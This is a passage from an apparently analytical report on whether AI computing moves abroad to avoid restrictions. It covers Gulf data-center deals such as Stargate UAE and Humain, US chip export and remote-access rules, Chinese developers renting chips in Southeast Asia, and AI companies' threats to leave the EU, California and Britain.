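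The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank that builds AI data centers in the United States. Epoch AI, which tracks the site in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, thinks that G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. It gives this timeline for the site:

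| Date | Stage | Computing power | H100 equivalents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Land clearing begins | 0 MW | 0 | – |
| November 2025 | Two buildings partly built | 0 MW | 0 | – |
| December 2026 (projected) | Two buildings operating | 200 MW | 253,000 | $7.6 billion |
| January 2028 (projected) | Whole project operating | 1,000 MW | 2,021,000 | $37.9 billion |

The first phase doesn't seem to have opened yet. Epoch AI's record, updated on November 18, 2026, still showed nothing running, and no opening appears to have been announced by early December. But Epoch AI's latest satellite image is a year old, so the record can't confirm this. The December date relies partly on a comparison with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late. The January 2028 date assumes that workers would soon start on eight more buildings, none of which was visible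 in November 2025. Epoch AI's explanation of these dates doesn't mention the war with Iran, which began in February 2026, so both dates may be too early.

The other 4 GW are much less certain. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase was expected to continue with added protection, while the rest would probably be spread over several sites. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under review. The article puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, about a fifth less than Epoch AI's estimate.

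Saudi Arabia's equivalent of G42 is Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims to build 1.9 GW of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). Saudi data centers of all kinds had a capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, so Humain would have to build about four times that in about four years to meet its 2030 target.

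Unlike Stargate UAE, Humain already has AI chips serving customers. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that systems with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, were running by September 2026, and that Humain and its partners plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027. In October Humain added plans for 84 MW of Nvidia systems. Funding may limit Humain's expansion more than ambition does. Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports one of its latest funding rounds. At Epoch AI's estimated cost for Abu Dhabi, about $38 million per megawatt, $667 million would pay for less than 18 MW.

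### What drew the projects to the Gulf

Of the possible explanations for the deals, diplomacy has the clearest evidence. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. The rule that eased exports to the UAE in July 2026, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), cited the country's help in the war with Iran and its investments in the American economy. Companies looking for cheap land and power don't usually need this kind of agreement between two presidents.

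The Gulf states also have money to invest. Humain's parent fund manages about $900 billion, and Gulf funds have reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). An AI company that wants such an investor has a reason to build in the investor's country. But the UAE is also paying for data centers in the United States, so getting Gulf investment doesn't always depend on building in the Gulf. Money is also getting tighter in Saudi Arabia, where the sovereign wealth fund has told its companies to rely less on its money and Humain is now looking for outside investors.

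Cheap energy attracts data centers to the Gulf, but the supply is limited. The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full capacity, it could use the equivalent of a quarter of the UAE's current power demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Unlike Kazakhstan, where many Bitcoin miners arrived unannounced, the UAE knows about this demand in advance, but it will still need new power stations.

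Speed seems to be a weaker reason to build in the Gulf than people often suppose. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a model in which connecting a 100 MW data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and 24 in the United States. Saving two months helps when chips go out of date quickly, but it doesn't explain the decision to build a 5 GW campus. These figures are averages, however, and a developer facing one of the longer American waits for a grid connection might save much more time by going abroad.

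Those queues are the best argument for calling the Gulf deals displacement. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, an August 2026 paper from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, lists the obstacles to building in the United States: grid connections that can take years, slow permits, scarce equipment and labor, and local opposition. But the paper, probably the Brookings analysis that Marks cited, treats a large move overseas as an open question and says that the United States gets power to new sites faster than most countries.

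The companies also had other customers in mind. The Commerce Department said the campus will let American cloud companies offer fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 2,000 miles of the UAE. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced models. If the chips end up serving these customers, a site in Texas would have been a poor substitute.

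There is hardly any evidence that lighter AI rules attracted anyone to the Gulf. Brookings mentions permissive rules on where data centers can be built, but not looser rules on AI itself. Four months before the deals, Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that required developers to report large training runs, so American developers had few AI rules to escape. An American company in Abu Dhabi also faces federal export controls on its chips that it would not face in Texas.

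### Did a restriction stop this capacity at home?

Stargate UAE does not appear to be a case of displacement. OpenAI and its partners were building data centers in the United States under the same name at the same time, and the UAE agreed to help pay for them as part of the deal. If the Emirati money allows more construction in the United States than would otherwise have happened, the deal increases computing in both countries. Although it is not a restriction, a shortage of power in the United States may still have made the offer more attractive.

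Humain has to offer investment to attract customers, which also suggests that restrictions elsewhere aren't sending it much business. It plans a venture capital fund of at least $10 billion that will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi Arabia or to employ people there. Kazakh mining companies, by contrast, didn't have to look for customers after China's ban.

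One deal might be an exception. The new Nvidia systems that Humain announced in October 2026 include 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Those 50 MW would count as displacement if the customer had tried to build in an American county and been refused, but not if it wanted to serve users in the Middle East or Humain offered it a good price. Researchers would need to investigate cases like this, but even if this one were displacement, it would amount to one twentieth of Stargate UAE's capacity.

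The full Stargate UAE project would need the equivalent of 2 million H100 chips. Because the supply of chips is inelastic, some of these would otherwise have gone to other buyers, including American ones, so the world's total computing will grow by less than the Gulf's does. The Commerce Department says that its July 2026 rule will not compromise construction in the United States, but the rule doesn't limit how many chips approved companies can buy.

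### American control over the chips

In May 2025, just before Trump's visit, the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to most of the world. But older rules still required a US license for each sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

The licenses came slowly. In November 2025, six months after the deals, the department allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". G42 had asked for 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, says a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 Blackwell chips. By that measure each company's allowance would use about 70 MW, although Just Security puts it at 100 MW.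 Even the higher figure is at most half of what Stargate UAE's first two buildings need. By July 2026 only a first batch had reached G42.

Officials had several reasons to hold back the chips. The Commerce Department reportedly wanted the UAE to make the investments it had promised first. Others in the government and Congress worried about the UAE's relationship with China and G42's reported ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei. Land, money and political support at the highest level weren't enough to get the chips delivered.

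The July 2026 rule moved the UAE into the same export category as many US allies but kept the license requirement for advanced chips. It exempted the Emirati government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Any other company in the UAE still needs a license.

Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is roughly right for G42 for now, but its exemption expires on April 6, 2027 unless the Commerce Department decides otherwise. The rule gives G42 and Core42 until then to become American companies or apply again. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define what becoming an American company would involve. G42 has held early talks about selling a majority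 stake to American companies, according to Hancock, which suggests it takes the deadline seriously. Saudi Arabia has no such exemption. Soliman, who also works for the consultancy McLarty Associates, told Hancock that Humain was bringing in outside investors partly to prepare for a similar arrangement.

The earlier licenses had limited Chinese customers' remote use of Gulf data centers, and Just Security warned that the July rule would remove these limits along with the licenses. A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed much of this gap in November. It requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that will supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the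 rule also covers a data center that takes on such customers after the chips arrive. The exemptions for G42 and the others don't override controls of this kind.

American influence will probably weaken as the chips are installed. Washington can refuse to send new ones, which matters a great deal while Stargate UAE is mostly empty and will matter again when its first chips are out of date. But it can't easily take back chips already running in Abu Dhabi. The conditions so far cover who may use the chips and how securely, not how developers train or test their models. American AI rules will apply in the Gulf only if Washington makes them a condition of supplying chips.

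### The Iranian strikes

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The attacks also cut the power, and sprinklers soaked some of the equipment. Iranian state media claimed that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had hit the Bahrain site because the site supported American military and intelligence work. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles struck Amazon's data centers in Bahrain, and the company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

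Stargate UAE is a potential target too. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of its location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. Emirati officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and may put the most sensitive data centers inside mountains. Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power lines that data centers depend on.

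The war also weakens the commercial case for building data centers in the Gulf. Just Security's model assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance at 0.5% of the capital cost. For a project as expensive as Stargate UAE, the insurance would cost about $190 million a year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE becomes less profitable than one in the United States. Just Security calls the assumptions relatively conservative, but a lasting peace would invalidate much of the calculation. Humain says its schedule hasn't changed.

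### The dispute over the deals

Soliman defends the deals on strategic grounds. He argues that the United States and China are competing over how much computing each can draw on, and that the United States can't keep its lead by building only at home. Partners with energy and money let it add capacity faster. American cloud companies also get a base for selling to Asia and Africa, where customers might otherwise choose Chinese technology. Washington also benefits from the terms, under which the UAE gave up AI cooperation with China, promised to check who uses the chips, and agreed to reserve the campus for American cloud companies and other approved providers. If the United States had refused, the Gulf states would still have had the money and electricity, and a reason to ask China for chips.

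The last point is less convincing in the short run, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia and Chinese companies want Huawei's too. It would be stronger if Chinese production grew.

Just Security argues that the United States gave up too much in July. The UAE had already made promises in exchange for a limited number of chips under strict conditions, and the United States then removed most of those conditions without any visible new commitment on China or Russia. The article also notes that the November 2025 approvals came after Sheikh Tahnoun paid $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency company that Trump's family had started with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. This doesn't prove that the payment led to the approvals, but it gives a future Congress or president a reason to reopen the deals. Trump has also complicated matters by threatening to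 tax American companies that build data centers abroad.

Brookings is more concerned with what happens once the data centers are running. A host government can use its own laws to demand data or change how a site operates. If American companies come to depend on Gulf capacity, the host also gains leverage in disputes that have nothing to do with AI, because moving elsewhere would be slow and expensive. Brookings compares this, with reservations, to the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips. (Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the companies that would have to live with any resulting rules.)

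How much leverage the UAE gains from hosting data centers depends on their scale. Nothing is running at Stargate UAE yet, so the country needs American chips far more than the United States needs its data centers. Even the full 1 GW would be small compared with American plans, since the Stratos project in Utah alone might use 9 GW. A finished 5 GW campus would give the UAE more leverage if a leading developer relied on it for training.

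Brookings asks which kinds of work should go to which countries, and under what conditions. Answering users' requests is the easiest work to justify placing in the Gulf. It benefits from being near users, and if a site fails, the operator can send the requests to another one, with some delay. Training the most capable models gains nothing from being near users, and losing a large training cluster could set a developer back by months. Research on new models is also harder to justify there, because it would put a developer's most valuable secrets at the site.

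Keeping training at home wouldn't remove the risk of theft, however. A data center needs the model's weights to answer requests, and an intruder who copied them in Abu Dhabi would have the finished model without having to train it.

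## Where did Chinese AI developers train models after the United States restricted chip exports?

Some of China's largest AI developers moved training to Southeast Asia, where they could rent the Nvidia chips that the United States would not let them buy. This is the clearest reported case of frontier AI work moving abroad because of a restriction. However, most of the evidence comes from unnamed people in the industry, and nobody has published a figure for how much training moved. In November 2026 the United States extended its controls to large-scale remote use of the chips. It is too early to know whether the work will stop, return to China or move again.

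### Why renting was allowed

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI. These controls limit another country's access to chips, whereas China's mining ban and Singapore's pause applied to activity within their own borders.

Until November 2026, US export controls covered the shipment of chips but largely not their use over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A data center in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company, although shipping the same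 chips to China would have required a license.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company receives them in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, therefore could not freely buy the chips for its own site in Johor, but it could rent them from a non-Chinese owner there. The Biden administration designed the AI Diffusion Rule partly to close this gap, but the Trump administration dropped the rule.

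Lawyers may still dispute whether every past arrangement was legal. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule contains "contestable assertions" about the status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

### What the Financial Times reported

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were among the Chinese companies training their newest large language models in Southeast Asian data centers. The article, which The Irish Times also ran as *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, relies on two people with direct knowledge. They said offshore training had increased steadily after April 2025, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia sold only in China. The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. Alibaba and ByteDance did not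 respond to requests for comment.

Two sources are limited evidence, but other reporting supports them. According to Asia Times, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers there, apparently without breaking any law. The New York Times has since reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, according to *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026).

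The case for displacement is stronger here than it was for Johor's earlier growth after Singapore's pause. The increase followed a specific restriction, and an operator in Singapore told the Financial Times that customers came because they needed the best chips. Training abroad was also less convenient, because Chinese technology companies may not take private data out of the country and must train in China when a Chinese client wants a model customized with its own data. A company with equally good chips at home would have had little reason to accept that inconvenience.

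Some Chinese demand for data centers in Southeast Asia has causes other than American export controls. Alibaba and ByteDance also use data centers there to serve customers outside China, and would need some of that capacity anyway. Chinese policy also gives developers a reason to use Nvidia chips abroad. In January 2026 the United States began considering sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, but the Chinese government wants data centers in China to favor domestic chips such as Huawei's. A developer that rents H200s in Johor for that reason is getting around a Chinese preference as much as an American control. The American control is the main obstacle for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States still bars Nvidia from selling to China.

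The Financial Times named one exception, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for capable, low-cost models. It trained in China on Nvidia chips acquired before the export bans, and Huawei had engineers working at DeepSeek's headquarters. The Information reported soon afterward that DeepSeek was also using thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled into China from data centers in Southeast Asia, according to The Decoder. Both reports place DeepSeek's training in China.

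### The missing total

When BIS announced its new rule, it did not say how much computing Chinese companies were renting abroad (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). The best available figures cover single projects or measure something slightly different.

The largest project with a published size is ByteDance's. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm, to install 36,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia. Washington allowed the Emirati company G42 slightly fewer Blackwell chips, 35,000, in November 2025. A B200 is roughly twice as fast as an H100, so the full set could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in less than three months. But Aolani said in March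 2026 that it was operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, or 4% of the planned $2.5 billion.

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's computing power from leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That figure excludes chips they rent, which count toward the owners' totals. Because Chinese companies own so little, even a moderate amount of renting could add substantially to the computing power they can use.

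Smuggling may have supplied more computing power than renting. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. At about 500,000 Blackwell chips per gigawatt, that is around 750,000 chips, or 20 times as many as in ByteDance's planned cluster. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) bases part of the case on a mismatch between Taiwan's export figures and China's import figures. It acknowledges that the figures include ordinary servers, but infers from the high average prices that many of the machines contain AI chips.

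Smuggled chips affect the leakage rate even though they don't move training to another country. If they let Chinese developers keep training at home, the export controls reduced training in China by less than they seemed to. We can't calculate what fraction of that reduction reappeared in Southeast Asia without knowing how large it was.

### The response in Washington

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clear authority over the remote use of chips. BIS's existing powers concern the movement of goods, so its authority over cloud contracts was uncertain. By August the Senate had not passed the bill, and the Commerce Department had shelved its own draft rules, including one that would have restricted chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

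The Chinese developer Moonshot AI increased the pressure to act in July 2026 when it released Kimi K3, which came close to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models in benchmark tests. A White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining banned Nvidia chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. Days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies rented chips. BIS issued the resulting rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

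The rule avoids the doubt about cloud contracts by attaching conditions to the chips. A supplier needs a license to ship or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world, including the Gulf, if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

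"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the chips that the United States will consider selling to China, up to and including the H200, must each score below 21,000. At 21,000 each, about 570 chips would reach the threshold, which is around 1% of the number needed for a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run lasting 90 days. ByteDance's planned cluster would have more than 60 times the threshold, while a small laboratory renting a few hundred chips might stay below it. BIS adds together the computing at data centers that operate as a linked group.

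Data centers that already served Chinese customers above the threshold must obtain a license by February 17, 2027 to continue, or they may lose access to future chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many it approves.

A second requirement covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on to others. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to these countries, even if the user has no connection with China, such as a Malaysian bank.

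One of the rule's two main exemptions covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. They can still receive chips in the five countries without a license, provided that BIS receives monthly reports. This exempts them only from the country requirement, so an American cloud company in Johor would still need a license to supply ByteDance above the threshold.

The other exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media. It could be valuable to ByteDance, because TikTok depends on such a system. Compliance may be hard to check, because the same chips can run a recommender one week and train a language model the next, and the data center's owner may not see which they are doing.

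### Early effects in Malaysia

Malaysia had a lot to lose from a dispute with Washington. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the country had attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021. On November 18 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should follow the American rule. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government also asked Washington to clarify the requirements and planned to notify 117 approved projects.

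A week later, Malaysia advised data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). One was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Since July 2025, Malaysia had required permits to send American AI chips onward, and before the new rule appeared it was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

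Even earlier, by November 13, bank executives said they had stopped about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. An investigation into chip smuggling had unsettled the industry, and banks expected new American controls. A week before, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* that Nvidia had also reportedly told cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. So the rule can't account for the whole slowdown, although some of it was a response to the expected rule.

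Chinese companies, by contrast, were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad before the United States tightened its controls. Reuters reported this on November 12, citing three unnamed people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). If they succeeded, rentals were unusually high just before the rule, and comparing later rentals with that month's would exaggerate any fall.

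*‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) describes how investors and lenders reconsidered projects that depended on Chinese demand after the rule. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four listed Southeast Asian countries, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Some of that business may return once BIS starts granting licenses.

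The rule probably won't reduce the world's total computing by nearly that much, because buyers in the United States and elsewhere will take most of the servers that don't reach Malaysia.

### Where the work could go next

Nobody has yet reported a Chinese developer moving training out of Southeast Asia because of the November rule. The Financial Times mentioned in 2025 that Chinese companies were expanding their access to data centers in the Middle East, but that was a year before the rule. A company that moved there now would escape the special requirement for the five countries, but the limit on serving Chinese customers would still apply. By contrast, Bitcoin miners who left Kazakhstan for Texas were no longer subject to Kazakhstan's rules.

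Chinese developers could train models in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. American authorities could easily monitor such sites, and Congress could prohibit this. The rule also depends on where a company has its headquarters, which gives some founders a reason to move the company and not just its computing, as the startup Manus had already done when it moved to Singapore.

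SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese laboratories may instead train in China and run inference overseas. That would roughly reverse the pattern of 2025, when they trained abroad and increasingly used Chinese chips for inference at home. China's commerce ministry has warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Those countermeasures could complicate any plan that depends on American suppliers.

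### A leak, or work still within reach?

One reading is that the export controls leaked until the United States widened their coverage (the share of relevant computing subject to the rules). For four years, Chinese developers could legally rent chips that they could not buy. If the aim was to slow Chinese AI, training a model in Johor undermined it about as much as training one in Beijing. In terms of the backfire condition, harm per unit was nearly the same in both places, so each rented chip canceled the benefit of one withheld from China.

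The other interpretation is that the work remained within reach of US restrictions because it still depended on American chips. Malaysia's government and banks responded within weeks, without the United States needing to send inspectors to Johor. Chinese developers also cannot easily switch suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations, which favors keeping the controls, calculates that even if Huawei increased its AI chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

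The first reading better describes the period up to November 2026, and the second explains why the United States could respond at all. But being able to stop the work later is less useful than stopping it at the time. Alibaba's Qwen models are free to download, so the United States can't take back whatever they gained from training in Southeast Asia. Its influence over chips already in Malaysian data centers comes mainly from the threat to withhold future shipments, and it has almost no influence over chips smuggled into China.

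That threat also works only while Nvidia's chips are much better or more plentiful than the alternatives. The rule makes rented American chips less dependable, which gives Chinese developers another reason to adapt their software to Huawei's. A shortage of Huawei's chips limits how fast they can switch now, but the United States will find it harder to restrict training on Chinese chips than the training that moved to Johor.

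## Have AI companies that threatened to leave a jurisdiction done so?

No leading AI developer appears to have left a jurisdiction because of an AI rule, although OpenAI has raised the possibility more than once. Companies have instead withheld or delayed products in the European Union, and OpenAI has shelved a data-center project in Britain, citing regulation as one reason. The startup Manus moved from China to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities still made it undo its sale to Meta.

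The best-documented cases all involve OpenAI, so they are weak evidence of how other developers would behave.

| Date | Threat, warning or withdrawal | Rule at issue | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI might "cease operating" in the EU | Draft AI Act | Two days later OpenAI had "no plans to leave", and it stayed |
| August 2024 | Engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California | SB 1047, a state AI safety bill | The governor vetoed the bill |
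| September 2025 | OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California | State review of OpenAI's restructuring | OpenAI denied any plan to leave, then agreed to keep its headquarters there |
| April 2026 | OpenAI shelved Stargate UK | Unspecified regulation, along with energy costs | The project was still on hold in July 2026 |

### OpenAI's warnings to Europe and California

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the European remark in London on May 24, 2023. The EU was still drafting its AI Act, and the wording at the time might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk" and subjected them to extra safety requirements. *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI would try to comply but that there were "technical limits to what's possible". OpenAI would stop operating in the EU only if it could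 not comply, which is a narrower threat than the headlines suggested.

Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, replied that the rules were not up for negotiation. On May 26 Altman wrote that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The EU had made no public concession in those two days, though Altman had told Reuters he had heard the draft would be "pulled back". OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September and in 2025 signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

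In California the dispute was over SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to plan how to shut them down in an emergency, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those that didn't comply. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Fortune (2024) summarized its position as a suggestion that companies would leave the state. OpenAI's letter (OpenAI, 2024) made a weaker claim. In it, the company warned that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and endorsed Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI did not say that it would do any of these things itself.

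Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024, so no company had to act on the warnings about leaving the state. Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little. OpenAI's parent organization was already a Delaware corporation, and California could still regulate it.

A year later Newsom signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. KQED reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it, while large business and technology groups opposed it. No leading developer seems to have publicly threatened to leave over SB 53 or to have left since it took effect in January 2026.

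### The reported plan to leave California in 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn its business into a for-profit company that could raise money more easily. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that its leaders had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* adds that opposition to the change threatened a $19 billion funding deal. The Journal called the idea a "last ditch effort", as quoted in Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). OpenAI responded that it had no plans to leave, which doesn't contradict the report because executives can discuss an option without planning to use it.

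Leaving would probably not have freed OpenAI from the review. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state, and state law extends this power to nonprofits from elsewhere that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI could have moved its head office to Texas and still have had to explain what would happen to the charity's assets in San Francisco. Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, was conducting its own review, which took more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

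On October 27, 2025, OpenAI signed an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) under which both the nonprofit and the new for-profit company would have their headquarters in California. This commitment is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission, and OpenAI can move either headquarters after giving 21 days' notice. The agreement covers only headquarters, so OpenAI can still train its models in Texas or Abu Dhabi.

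### The British project that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI has come closest to withdrawing from a country with Stargate UK, a data center project it put on hold in April 2026, citing concerns about regulation and high energy costs. It had announced the project in September 2025, during a visit by President Trump, as a smaller counterpart to the American Stargate data centers. The partners were Nvidia and the British company Nscale, and the main site was to be a business park in North Tyneside, in northeast England.

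It isn't clear how much there was to withdraw. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reports the Guardian's finding that OpenAI had apparently never visited the main site before announcing the project. According to a Chinese summary of the investigation, 凤凰网's *英国“星际之门”项目被曝为“空头支票”，OpenAI从未实地考察核心选址* (2026), official records showed no meeting between the local authority and either OpenAI or Nscale, and £20 billion of the £30 billion in "potential" investment that the government had advertised was hypothetical. One source said the government had urgently needed something big to announce. If the data center was never likely to open, regulation did not stop it, and there was no computing to displace.

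OpenAI says it will go ahead when conditions, including regulation and energy costs, support long-term investment. It did not say which regulation it meant, and Britain had no dedicated AI law at the time. Energy was a problem for Microsoft, which left another British AI data-center project in October 2026 because of delays in getting electricity, according to *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (Patrizio, 2026).

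### Products withheld from the EU

Companies have several times carried out a milder threat, to withhold a product from the EU or release it there later than elsewhere. Google opened its Bard chatbot to most of the world in May 2023 but to the EU only in July, after Irish regulators asked questions about privacy. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its AI assistant when the same regulators objected to its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. It launched a limited version there in March 2025.

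Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to work with rivals' products. Apple Intelligence reached European iPhones about nine months later. Live translation through Apple's earphones also arrived about three months late. But Apple kept withholding iPhone Mirroring, which lets people control their phone from a computer and has little to do with AI.

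Meta went further with some of its Llama models, whose weights developers outside the EU could download. In 2024 it said it would not release the versions that could process images in the EU, because European regulation was too unpredictable. The license for Llama 3.2 then excluded people living in the EU and companies based there from using those versions. Llama 4 had a similar exclusion in 2025. European developers therefore could not build with these models, though Europeans could still use products that companies elsewhere had built with them.

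Most of these disputes concerned privacy or competition law rather than the AI Act, so they are poor evidence that AI safety rules drive products away. They also didn't move any development elsewhere. Meta trained Llama in the same places whether or not people in the EU could download it. Europeans had to wait, but most products arrived within a year, sometimes with fewer features or with changes that regulators had wanted.

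### Why moving the company rarely escapes the rule

The AI Act is largely a market-access rule, meaning it applies to anyone who places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based or the product was made. A San Francisco company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Paris has the same duties as a company in Paris. The Act also covers some foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU.

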